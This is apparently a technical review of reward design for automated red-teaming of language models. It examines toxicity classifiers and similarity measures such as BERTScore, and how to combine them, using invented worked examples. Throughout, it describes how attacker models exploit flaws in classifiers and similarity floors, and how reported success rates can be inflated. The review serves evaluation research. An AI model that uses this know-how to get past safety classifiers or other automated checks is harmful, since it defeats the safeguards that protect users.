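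The four examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often, because Lee and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The cause is also unclear because RoBERTa scored the prompt and response together. The high scores could come from the hateful request, from the words repeated in the refusal, or from both. Scoring each refusal on its own would have helped separate these explanations.

The same classifier also erred in the other direction, giving a score of 0.00 to an answer in which GPT-2 explained why men cannot succeed at the United Nations.

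With Llama Guard as the reward, the printed examples show target models complying with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard can reduce the problem, and they used it for all their target models with safety training. Their best method reached a toxicity rate of 85% on Gemma-2b-it. However, Llama Guard supplied the reward and also scored the results, so any of its errors that the attacker had learned to exploit would count as successes. The check on RoBERTa was more convincing because the second classifier had played no part in the reward. Perez and colleagues had advised confirming apparent successes with other classifiers or human annotators.

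A similarity term probably would not prevent this kind of reward gaming when the reference prompt is hateful, because a refusal can still repeat the prompt's words. The risk is smaller when the reference prompt is harmless.

Later work, including Yun and colleagues in 2025, has kept classifiers as rewards. Hartmann and colleagues see an advantage in guard models such as Llama Guard because the tester can supply a written policy defining what counts as harmful. But the definition then depends on who writes the policy, so two teams that report results "with Llama Guard" may have measured different things. Hartmann and colleagues did not test the classifiers, so their assessment does not show how often an attacker can fool a guard model.

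### Perspective API and results that no longer compare

Many published toxicity figures come from Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study it, and 61 of them used it to evaluate language models, including in red teaming. Jigsaw will end the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure partly to lower demand for such a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another.

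Comparisons between Perspective scores from different dates were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers and often without telling users. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts whose published scores date from before September 2020. When they rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop, but their counts give about 46%. The number of full source sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to about 5,000.

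They also rescored the stored answers of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. Although the answers were unchanged, 13 models got new values on HELM's main toxicity measure, which changed 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, although its toxic fraction fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Attack success rates also depend on the version of the classifier. Suppose one team reported in 2020 that its attack succeeded on 40% of prompts, and another team reported 25% in 2023 against the same target model. If both used Perspective, the two attacks could be equally effective, and the second rate could be lower only because a newer version of the classifier gave the same outputs lower toxicity scores. An update during a long search would also change the reward while the attacker was still learning from it.

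Until the closure, researchers can correct for this by rescoring old and new responses on the same day, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. They also recommend publishing the responses with the date of scoring. After 31 December, nobody will be able to rescore anything with Perspective or repeat a search that used it as the reward. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a replacement with Perspective on the same texts. The archive will not contain scores for the answers that a new search draws from a target model.

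The replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the underlying model can change without notice, as Perspective's did. If a classifier's weights are public, testers can keep a fixed copy, which lets anyone with the saved responses check the scores years later. A fair comparison with older attack results requires rescoring the original responses. Where a team never published them, Pozzobon and colleagues advise treating the scores as out of date.

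## The similarity term: BERTScore and its alternatives

The similarity term (S) reduces a pair of prompts to one number, which should be high when the prompts mean the same thing. The simplest approach is to count the words they share, but this can favor a sentence with a different meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two standard word-matching measures compare sentences with "people like foreign cars". Both measures score "people like visiting places abroad", which shares two words with the original, above "consumers prefer imported cars", which keeps the meaning but shares only one word.

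Zhang and colleagues proposed BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their contextual embeddings. They designed it to grade machine translations and image captions against texts written by people. In a joint reward, it grades the altered prompt against the reference prompt. Its errors matter more in this use because an attacker can exploit them, as it can a toxicity classifier's errors.

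### How BERTScore works

A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa turns every token in each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The embedding is contextual, meaning it depends on the surrounding words, so "late" gets different numbers in "a late train" and "my late grandfather". The cosine between two embeddings measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

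BERTScore calculates the cosine between every token of one text and every token of the other. Each token then takes its best match, and several tokens may share the same one. With the prompts in their new roles, the formulas are:

recall = average, over the reference prompt's tokens, of the best cosine with any token in the altered prompt

precision = average, over the altered prompt's tokens, of the best cosine with any token in the reference prompt

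F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference text is "late colleague" and the altered text is "late coworker Bob", with one token per word and invented cosines:

| | late | coworker | Bob | Best match in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **late** | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| **colleague** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Best match in the column** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |

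Recall averages the best match in each row: (0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875. Precision averages the best match in each column: (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.783. F1 is 0.827. The two copies of "late" match at 0.95 instead of 1 because the words around them differ.

A tester can also make rare tokens count for more than common ones by weighting each token by −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. If "not" occurs in one text in five and "colleague" in one in a thousand, their weights are 1.6 and 6.9. Zhang and colleagues found that this sometimes helps a little and sometimes doesn't. It could do harm in a prompt search, because "not" gets a low weight even though it can reverse the meaning of a request.

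BERTScore is fast enough to calculate at every step of a search. Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 sentence pairs per second on a single graphics card that is now old. Generating the target model's answers will usually take much longer than scoring them.

### Why recall alone hardly penalises added text

If the attacker removes "Bob" from the example, precision rises from 0.783 to 0.875, but recall stays at 0.875. Recall measures only how well each token of the reference prompt matches its closest token in the altered prompt, so extra tokens can't lower it if the embeddings stay fixed. In practice, recall may move slightly, because added words change the context and so the embeddings. But an attacker rewarded for recall alone could copy the reference prompt and add any amount of text.

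Precision has the opposite weakness. If the altered text is just "late", precision is 0.95 even though half of the original is missing. Recall falls to 0.65, and F1 is 0.77 because it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, but the best version of BERTScore depends on the task. On image captions, recall correlated at 0.89 with human judgments, F1 at only 0.32, and precision at about −0.1. Perhaps people mind a caption that leaves something out more than one that adds a detail. In an altered prompt, an added instruction can matter as much as a missing one, so the similarity term has to include precision.

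### Rescaling

Cosines can run from −1 to 1, but real BERTScores occupy a much narrower range. According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the measure's creators, scores from the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They pair sentences at random, so that most pairs have almost nothing in common, and use the average score of these pairs as a baseline b:

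rescaled score = (S − b) / (1 − b)

A pair that is no closer than two random sentences now gets about 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. With b = 0.7, the F1 of 0.827 in the example becomes 0.42.

The documentation for the software package *bert-score 0.3.13* includes an example scored with the large RoBERTa model. The same texts get an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences would therefore get a raw score of about 0.83, which could be mistaken for strong similarity.

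The high baseline also makes precision less effective at penalizing added text. Suppose the attacker copies the reference prompt exactly and adds an equal number of unrelated tokens, each with a best match of 0.83. Recall is 1, precision is 0.915, and the raw F1 is still 0.956. Rescaling lowers the F1 to 0.74.

Rescaling never changes which of two prompts scores higher under the same model, and Zhang and colleagues intended it only to make scores easier to read. But with b = 0.83, it makes every difference in S about six times as large, so S has more influence on a joint reward that adds S to T.

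### Sentence embeddings and edit distance

Sentence-embedding similarity represents each text as a single vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Many older attacks on text classifiers used vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Google released in 2018. The limit of 0.98 that Morris and colleagues imposed on TextFooler was a cosine between these vectors. Newer encoders also produce sentence vectors, but each has its own scale, so a cosine of 0.8 may mean different things for different encoders.

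With these encoders, the similarity score usually stays high when an attacker rewords or reorders a prompt and drops when the subject changes. But because one vector represents the whole text, a changed name or an extra clause in a long prompt may hardly move it. BERTScore compares individual tokens and is more sensitive to wording, but it also averages over all the tokens, so a single changed word matters less as the prompt gets longer.

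Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words needed to turn one text into another, and ignores meaning. The table gives the number of word edits from the reference prompt "What should I say to a colleague who is always late?"

| Altered prompt | Word edits | Same request? |
|---|---|---|
| What should I not say to a colleague who is always late? | 1 | No, reversed |
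| What should I tell a coworker who is always late? | 3 | Yes |
| What should a colleague who is always late say to me? | 6 | No, roles swapped |
| How do I talk to someone at work who never turns up on time? | 11 | Yes |

A limit of two edits would allow only the reversed question and reject both paraphrases. Edit distance is still useful for testing whether tiny changes affect the target model and for showing a reader exactly what changed. It also limits additions strictly, because every added word counts as one edit.

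A rewrite can have a high BERTScore and still be many edits away from the original. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, rewrote political claims to test fact-checking systems. The successful rewrites had average BERTScores of 0.84 to 0.86 after rescaling, but they were 70 to 86 character edits away from originals that averaged 103 characters. Much of that distance came from added length, since the rewrites averaged 132 to 159 characters. A strict limit on edits would have rejected most of them.

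### Small edits that reverse the meaning

BERTScore can also rate the reversed question in the table above the paraphrase. Suppose the eleven original words match their copies at 0.98 and the added "not" has a best match of 0.85. Recall is then 0.98, precision 0.969 and F1 0.975. The paraphrase about someone who never turns up on time might score 0.92, because it uses different words. A search with a similarity floor (minimum score) of 0.95 would then accept the reversal and reject the paraphrase.

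The reversal may also raise T, because the target model could well answer with a list of rude remarks to avoid. The joint reward would then score a different question as a successful attack that is similar to the reference prompt.

Opposites cause the same trouble as "not". *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains that words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so language models learn similar embeddings for them. In its example, a translation that reverses the sentiment of the original still gets a BERTScore of 0.85. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports the same figure as the average for translations with one error serious enough to distort the sentiment. The average for translations with one minor error was at most three points away. This gap is more informative than the 0.85 itself, whose meaning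 depends on the model used to compute the score, and it suggests that no floor on the score could separate serious errors from minor ones well.

Early evidence on negation comes from BERT, the language model that BERTScore is named after. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which BERT completed sentences with the name of a category. When the experimenter added "not" to a sentence, BERT still gave the category that fitted the original. In another experiment, researchers scored 20 pairs of sentences with measures that included BERTScore and Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, and the negated pairs still got high similarity scores. The sample was small, but larger tests had similar results.

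Zhang and colleagues tested how well BERTScore handles word order using PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a real paraphrase scores higher than a pair with different meanings, where guessing would give 50%. BERTScore achieved 76% on ordinary pairs of questions and 69% on the swapped ones, while BLEU, a word-matching measure, fell from 71% to 53%. These results clearly support their conclusion that BERTScore is more robust. But it still ranked the swapped pairs wrongly in nearly a third of comparisons, which is a high error rate for a measure that has to stop an attacker from changing the question.

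*MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) used a harder comparison. For each original sentence, it took a paraphrase and a near-copy with one error, then checked which of the two a measure scored higher. For "Emerging economies will remain weak," the paraphrase was "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the near-copy was "Emerging economies won't remain weak." Other near-copies had a changed name, number or pronoun, such as one that changed trade worth $100 billion a year to $814 billion. BERTScore performed at or below chance on this test.

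These results seem to conflict with *DEMETR* (2022), where BERTScore scored the correct text higher in 96% to nearly 100% of cases for six kinds of grammatical error, including swapped word order. Chen and Eger attribute the difference to what each test compares. *DEMETR* compares a translation with a damaged copy of itself, so BERTScore only has to be slightly lower for the damaged copy. In Chen and Eger's test, the damaged text has an advantage because it shares nearly all its words with the original.

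A search compares prompts that differ only by a "not", and it also compares negated copies with accurate paraphrases. In the first case, S will probably score the prompt that keeps the original meaning higher, but by so little that a small rise in T can outweigh the difference. In the second, S may score the negated copy higher. A fixed floor on S has the second problem, because it applies the same threshold to every prompt, however the attacker produced it.

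Testers can check their similarity measure before using it in a search. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates test sentences for this automatically. It turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part, and converts the graph back into text. "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake", whereas a genuine paraphrase is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent." The program can also add a negation or replace a word with its opposite. Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. A similarity measure that often scores the altered sentences above the paraphrases is a poor way to catch prompts whose meaning has been reversed.

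One remedy is to add a check based on natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. Chen and Eger treat two sentences as equivalent if each implies the other. In their tests, combining this with existing measures improved robustness by 15% to 30%. The method is harder to apply to prompts, because many are questions or instructions, and it isn't obvious what a question implies. Another option is to ask a large language model whether the meaning is the same. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) does this, partly because embedding-based measures are likely to score "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work" as very similar. But the language model also makes errors, and an attacker could learn to exploit those instead.

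### Choosing a similarity floor

The minimum similarity score has to be high enough to stop the attacker from changing the subject, but low enough to leave it more than a few options to try. Raw scores have no natural point at which the meaning changes, so the tester has to choose the minimum by some other means.

In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) present PromptAttack, which alters texts so that a language model misclassifies them, such as by calling a negative film review positive. For each task, they set the minimum BERTScore to the average raw BERTScore of the altered texts in AdvGLUE, an existing adversarial collection. These minimums ranged from 0.924 to 0.938. When a new text failed the check, PromptAttack used the original text instead, so the failed attempt could not count as a success.

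Setting the minimum at AdvGLUE's average score is a strange choice because, unless the scores are very lopsided, about half of AdvGLUE's own texts would fail, even though Xu and colleagues regarded them as carefully filtered. The method also doesn't test at what score the meaning starts to change. Xu and colleagues do give examples with scores below 0.85 in which the meaning had clearly changed. But they used the large RoBERTa model, for which unrelated sentences average about 0.83, so we can infer little from those examples about texts that score 0.90.

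The checks lowered the success rate of one version of PromptAttack against GPT-3.5 from 59.9% to 42.5%. The floor may not account for the whole drop, because Xu and colleagues also limited small edits to 15% of the words. They lifted that limit for attacks that rewrote whole sentences, where a good paraphrase might change most of the words.

A tester can also use human judgments to set the floor. Suppose people mark whether the two prompts in each of 100 pairs mean the same thing. A floor of 0.70 accepts 80 pairs, of which 16 changed in meaning. A floor of 0.80 accepts 50, of which 3 changed. The higher floor cuts the share of accepted pairs that changed in meaning from 20% to 6%, but it also rejects 17 more pairs that kept their meaning. Which floor is better depends on whether the tester would rather miss some real failures of the target model or report some false ones.

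Bethany and colleagues chose their floors this way, using three annotators and 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims from across the range of similarity scores. To keep false acceptances low, they set the floors at 0.77 for a rescaled BERTScore and 0.61 for the cosine between sentence embeddings. A rewrite also had to pass two checks by language models, one for unchanged meaning and one for fluent wording.

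The annotators' agreement on whether two claims meant the same thing had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half of the pairs by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed on about 80%. That is respectable for such a fuzzy question, but people still disagree about many pairs near the boundary, which limits how precise any similarity floor can be.

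Another weakness is that the 200 pairs were not outputs of the finished attack, as Bethany and colleagues acknowledge, and the measure may be wrong more often on those outputs. The successful rewrites used more words such as "might" and "potentially" than the originals. Such words can weaken a claim, as in "The bridge might be closed" compared with "The bridge is closed", but Bethany and colleagues treat the change as one of style, and BERTScore would probably rate the two sentences as very close. People would have to read the attack's outputs to determine how often the meaning survived.

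The two sets of floors also can't be compared directly, because the 0.93 in PromptAttack is a raw score and the 0.77 used by Bethany and colleagues is rescaled. With a baseline of 0.83, PromptAttack's floors become roughly 0.55 to 0.63 after rescaling, which is lower than 0.77. Even this doesn't prove that Bethany and colleagues were stricter, because they calculated BERTScore with a different language model, a version of DeBERTa, whose embeddings have a different geometry and a different baseline. A proper comparison would require scoring the same pairs of texts with both set-ups and seeing which pairs each one rejects. At a minimum, a report of a BERTScore floor should state the model, the layer the embeddings come from, and whether the scores are rescaled. The software prints all of this in a short code next to the score.

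Papers also differ in how they handle texts that fall below the similarity floor. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a floor of 0.8 on sentence-embedding similarity but keeps the best candidate even when every candidate falls below it. This exception makes the floor closer to a preference, so the average similarity of the accepted texts is more informative than the floor.

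### When BERTScore measures success instead of closeness

A reward can include BERTScore without measuring similarity between prompts. *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad, 2024) uses it to compare the target model's answer with a sentence that agrees to the request. The closer the answer is to that sentence, the more reward the attacker gets. BERTScore therefore measures whether the attack worked, as T does in a joint reward. The reward doesn't compare the altered prompt with the reference prompt, so a high score isn't evidence that a person or a filter would overlook the attack.

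The blind spots described above also apply here. Suppose the desired answer is "Sure, here is a poem about your colleague." The refusal "Sorry, I can't write a poem about your colleague" shares many of its words, while an answer that begins directly with a poem about an empty chair shares almost none. BERTScore could well rate the refusal higher, and the attacker would then learn to prefer prompts that fail.

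## Five ways to combine toxicity and similarity

After choosing a toxicity term (T) and a similarity term (S), a tester must decide how to combine them. That choice determines how much similarity the attacker may give up for a more toxic answer. The main options are a weighted sum, a similarity floor, a product, a constraint enforced by a penalty, and a search for the whole trade-off curve. These methods can select different prompts from the same candidates.

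Suppose an attacker has found five candidates for one reference prompt. The numbers are invented, and S is rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0.

| Prompt | What the attacker did | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left the reference prompt unchanged | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| B | Replaced one word | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| C | Reworded part of the question | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| D | Kept the subject but asked something else about it | 0.90 | 0.45 |
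| E | Changed the subject | 0.97 | 0.10 |

From A to E, the answers get more toxic and the prompts get less similar to the reference prompt. None of the five beats another on both terms, so they all lie on the trade-off curve.

No published reward seems to add the toxicity of a response to a BERTScore between the altered prompt and the reference prompt. The closest rewards combine their scores in one of these five ways but replace the toxicity score or the similarity score with a different measure.

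### Weighted sum

The simplest joint reward is

T + λ × S

The weight λ sets how much toxicity must rise to make up for a loss of similarity. With λ = 1, an attack that loses 0.10 of similarity gets a higher reward only if its toxicity rises by more than 0.10. With λ = 2, its toxicity must rise by more than 0.20.

| Weight λ | A | B | C | D | E | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.98 | E |
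| 1 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.07 | D |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.17 | B |
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.98 | 3.52 | 2.70 | 1.37 | A |

E scores highest when λ is below 0.2, D from there to about 1.28, B from there to about 3.13, and A above that. The highest scorer changes where the sums for two candidates are equal. For D and B, 0.90 + 0.45λ = 0.30 + 0.92λ gives λ = 0.60/0.47, or about 1.28.

Prompt C does not score highest at any weight λ. At λ = 1.27 the best prompt is D, with a similarity of 0.45, and at λ = 1.29 it is B, with a similarity of 0.92. A tester who wants a prompt between these two cannot get it by adjusting λ.

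C never has the highest weighted sum because it lies just inside the convex hull of the five prompts. The hull is the outline a string would make if stretched around the prompts on a plot of toxicity against similarity, and the prompt with the highest weighted sum always lies on it. Between B and D, the hull is a straight line. At C's similarity of 0.76, that line has a toxicity of 0.504, while C has only 0.48.

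The same result follows without the picture. An attacker that used B 66% of the time and D 34% of the time would, on average, match C's similarity and draw slightly more toxicity. This mixture therefore has a higher weighted sum than C at every λ. Its sum is an average of B's and D's, so at every λ at least one of them must also have a higher sum than C.

C falls just short of the line. If its toxicity were 0.55 instead of 0.48, it would score highest for any λ between about 1.13 and 1.56. An error of 0.07 is ordinary when T is estimated from a handful of responses, so whether a weighted sum can find a prompt like C may depend on chance.

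If T is a probability, the weight loosely limits how far the attacker can stray. T cannot exceed 1, so no prompt can gain more than 0.95 in toxicity over A. With λ = 2, a prompt with a similarity below 0.525 can never score higher than the unchanged reference prompt. If T is a logit, it has no upper limit, and an extreme enough answer can outweigh any loss of similarity. Hardy and colleagues note that attackers trained by reinforcement learning can produce nonsensical prompts even when the reward includes a term for realism.

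### A published weighted sum with the similarity term switched off

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use a reward with the same shape:

α × attack score + (1 − α) × S

Here S is the cosine between the Universal Sentence Encoder's vectors for the original and altered texts. Dividing by α gives a weighted sum with λ = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1. The chatbot experiments used every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the invented example, those eleven settings would select A three times, B twice, D four times and E twice, and C would not be selected even with a finer grid.

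The attack score differs from the toxicity term. In the experiments on classifiers that judged whether one sentence follows from another, it is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. For chatbots, it is how far the altered prompt reduced the confidence of a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, in the correct label for the prompt. Chen and colleagues used this score to avoid querying the target model during training. They judged the target model's responses only afterwards, so the toxicity of the response never entered the reward.

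Across 99 training configurations for chatbots, no value of α was consistently better than the others. All the main results use α = 1, which switches the similarity term off. Even without that term, the altered prompts in the chatbot tests had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, probably because the attacker could replace only a few tokens.

The training reward seems to have made little difference in this set-up. Even α = 0, which gives the attack score no weight and trains the attacker only to stay similar, was not consistently worse than the other settings. During the attack, a separate search chose which tokens to replace and which replacements to keep, and that search may have mattered more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an attacker can preserve similarity without weakening the attack.

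### How rescaling changes the weight

A weight means little without the scale of the score it multiplies. Suppose a tester rescales BERTScore with a baseline of b = 0.85. The similarity part of the reward becomes

λ × (S − 0.85) / 0.15 = (λ / 0.15) × S − a constant

The constant is the same for every prompt, so it does not affect which prompt scores highest. A weight of λ on the rescaled score therefore has the same effect as a weight of λ/0.15, or about 6.7λ, on the raw score.

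Suppose the similarities for A through E were rescaled with this baseline. The raw scores would then be 1.000, 0.988, 0.964, 0.918 and 0.865. With λ = 1, D has the highest combined score if the similarities are rescaled, but E has the highest if they are raw (1.835 against 1.818 for D), even though E is about a different subject. Two teams could therefore both report λ = 1 and have run quite different searches.

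The scale of T has the same effect. If the tester uses logits instead of probabilities in the example, E scores highest until λ reaches 3.65 rather than 0.2.

Normalising the scores removes this problem. For each score, the tester subtracts the mean across a group of prompts and divides by the standard deviation. Raw and rescaled BERTScores would then give identical results, because stretching or shifting a score does not change how many standard deviations a prompt is from the mean. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each part of their attacker's reward before adding the parts, because when the parts are added first, those that vary least have too little influence on training. Raw BERTScore would be one of these because its range is narrow.

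There is only weak evidence that normalising helps. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers and target models against each other, then repeated the training with a plain weighted sum. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, succeeded 30.4% of the time against target models trained with the plain sum, compared with 21.8% for the full method. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviation for the plain sum was 14.9 percentage points. These figures also measure the safety of the target models, so they are only indirect evidence about the attackers.

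Normalising also makes the weight depend on how much similarity varies within the group. If every prompt in a group has a similarity between 0.990 and 0.992, those differences affect the reward as much as differences between 0.2 and 0.9 would in another group. An attacker that already stays close to the reference prompt would still receive a strong signal from differences that no reader could see.

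### Similarity floor

With a floor, the reward is

T if S is at least the floor, and 0 otherwise

A floor of 0.70 rules out D and E, and C is the most toxic of the remaining three. Any of the five prompts can score highest, depending on the floor: E with a floor of up to 0.10, D up to 0.45, C up to 0.76, B up to 0.92, and A above that. Floors therefore avoid the weighted sum's problem with C.

Rewards with a similarity floor are also easier to convert between scales. With b = 0.85, a floor of 0.70 on the rescaled score becomes 0.955 on the raw score and accepts the same prompts. Replacing the probability with a logit does not change which accepted prompt has the highest T, but the tester would have to discard rejected prompts instead of giving them 0, since a logit can be negative.

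Extra similarity above the floor does not increase the reward. A prompt with T = 0.49 and S = 0.71 scores higher than one with T = 0.48 and S = 0.99, even though most testers would prefer the second. Because the attacker can raise its reward by trading spare similarity for toxicity, the prompts it finds will tend to have similarity just above the floor. The accuracy of the similarity measure matters most in that range, because people are most likely to disagree there about whether the meaning has been preserved.

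Below the floor, the attacker gets no guidance. A prompt with S = 0.69 and one with S = 0.10 both get zero reward, although the first needs only a small change to pass. This can stall reinforcement learning if nearly all the attacker's early rewrites fail. An evolutionary search has less trouble because it can start from the reference prompt, which always passes, and change it gradually.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also uses a threshold to keep altered texts close to the originals, but has a language model rate the similarity. The paper argues that BERTScore cannot guide an attacker towards greater similarity because a text could still score high after an adjective is replaced with its opposite. This conclusion seems too strong for prompts that change the subject completely, because BERTScore can usually detect them. The objection is serious when the threshold is high, though, because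 a reversed question that passes receives the same reward as a faithful one.

### A floor on the average

A tester can apply the floor to the average similarity of all the altered prompts rather than to each prompt's similarity. A floor on the average is much easier to satisfy.

Suppose the attacker uses B 53% of the time and D 47% of the time. The average similarity is 0.70, which meets the floor, and the average toxicity is 0.58. If every prompt had to meet the floor, the attacker's best choice would be C, with a toxicity of 0.48. The extra toxicity comes from D, whose similarity of 0.45 is far below the floor. B's high similarity offsets D's low similarity in the average.

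The difference in the attack success rate is even larger. If a toxicity score above 0.5 counts as a success, the mixture succeeds 47% of the time, while C never does. A floor on each prompt would have rejected all of the mixture's successful prompts.

A cruder attacker, given many reference prompts, could leave two-thirds of them unchanged and replace the rest with unrelated questions like E. The average similarity would still be 0.70, and the success rate would be 33%. A tester who published only these two averages would appear to have found many small changes that make the model fail, even though the attacker had found none.

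### Product

The product, T × S, is low if either term is low. The five prompts score 0.05, 0.28, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.10, so D scores highest. E is almost as toxic as a prompt can be, but its low similarity reduces its product to 0.10.

The product has no weight to choose, but it still fixes the trade-off between toxicity and similarity. Halving the similarity raises the score only if the toxicity more than doubles. A tester who wants similarity to count for more can raise S to a power greater than 1. With T × S², B scores 0.25, C scores 0.28 and D scores 0.18, so C is now the best of the five.

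C can score highest here because the logarithm of T × S² is log T + 2 × log S, a weighted sum on a different scale. On the logarithmic scale, C lies outside the line between B and D. So whether a prompt is on the convex hull depends partly on how the tester chose to measure toxicity and similarity.

Products are sensitive to the scale of the scores being multiplied. If the tester uses the raw BERTScores with b = 0.85, E outscores D, with 0.97 × 0.865 = 0.839 against 0.826. A raw score never gets close to 0, so multiplying by it barely lowers the score of a prompt that changes the subject. Multiplying the product by a weight λ would not help, because it would change every prompt's score by the same factor. Logits cause a worse problem because they can be negative. A prompt with a logit of −2 scores −2 if S = 1 and −1 if S = 0.5, so the attacker would get a higher reward for a less similar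 prompt.

The clearest published use of a product is the score that Bullwinkel and colleagues give to the attacker's own prompt. A language model rates from 0 to 10 how faithful the prompt is to a stated goal (f), how well it follows the attacker's instructions (c) and how coherent it is (h). The score is

f × (c + h) / 200

A coherent prompt that has drifted to another goal might get f = 1, c = 10 and h = 10. The formula gives it 0.10, whereas an average of the three ratings would give 7 out of 10. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the product to stop the attacker from drifting to easier goals.

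Their score for the target model's answer has the same form, multiplying a rating of how well the answer fits the goal by the sum of its harmfulness and level of detail, so a harmful answer to some other question scores zero. They then normalise the two scores and add them, giving the prompt's score half the weight of the answer's. The reward is therefore a weighted sum of products, and a better answer can still make up for a somewhat less faithful prompt.

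The faithfulness rating serves much the same purpose as S with a harmful reference prompt. But it compares the prompt with a goal, so it doesn't restrict the wording. A prompt ten times as long as the goal could get the highest rating.

### A harmonic mean, and a different kind of consistency

*ROSE* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines scores with the harmonic mean, which BERTScore uses to combine precision and recall into F1. Applied to T and S, it gives the five prompts scores of 0.10, 0.45, 0.59, 0.60 and 0.18. D still scores highest, but C is now almost equal to it.

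When one score is much lower than the other, the harmonic mean is roughly twice the lower one. For E, raising the toxicity from 0.97 to 1.00 adds less than 0.001 to the reward, while raising the similarity from 0.10 to 0.13 adds about 0.05. The attacker therefore increases the reward most by improving the lower score.

ROSE first combines toxicity with a score for topic diversity, then combines the result with a consistency score. This order gives consistency as much weight as toxicity and diversity together. If all three scores start at 0.8, lowering toxicity to 0.4 reduces the reward to 0.64, while lowering consistency to 0.4 instead reduces it to 0.53.

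This resembles a joint reward for toxicity and similarity, and is closer to one than RL-ATTACK in one respect, because a language model rates how toxic the target model's response is. But the consistency score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original harmless prompt and the response, and does not involve the altered prompt. An attacker could rewrite the whole prompt and still get a high score, as long as the response stayed on the original subject.

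That suits Ding and colleagues, who want toxic answers that arise in realistic situations. But a very good attack could score low on consistency. If changing one word made the target model abandon the question and insult the user, the response would have little in common with the original prompt.

### A constraint enforced by a penalty

A penalty lets the attacker go below the similarity floor but charges it for doing so. With a floor of 0.70, the reward is

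T − μ × max(0, 0.70 − S)

Here μ sets the size of the penalty. A, B and C have no penalty. D is 0.25 below the floor and E is 0.60 below it, so their rewards are 0.90 − 0.25μ and 0.97 − 0.60μ. E has the highest reward when μ is below 0.2, D when μ is between 0.2 and 1.68, and C when μ is above 1.68.

With a large enough μ, the penalty therefore gives the same result as the floor, but it also rewards the attacker for getting closer to the floor. A prompt with S = 0.69 earns more than an equally toxic prompt with S = 0.10, so an attacker that starts below the floor can learn to raise S. Nöther and colleagues also use a penalty to keep altered prompts close to their reference prompts.

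If μ is too small, the attacker will simply accept the penalty. If μ is too large, an attacker that often falls below the floor may learn to avoid the risk by copying the reference prompt. The right size also depends on the scale of T. If T uses logits instead of probabilities, μ must exceed about 9.1 before C scores higher than D.

If the tester squares the shortfall, the penalty for small violations is tiny. A prompt that misses the floor by 0.01 is penalized by only 0.0001μ, so altered prompts can end up just below the floor. That may be acceptable if the floor was a rough guess, but the tester should not then describe it as a minimum.

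A tester can raise μ whenever the prompts break the constraint and lower it when they satisfy it, instead of guessing a value. According to Ding and colleagues, an earlier attacker called DiveR-CT adjusts its reward weights using Lagrange duality, a mathematical method for constrained problems that works in a similar way.

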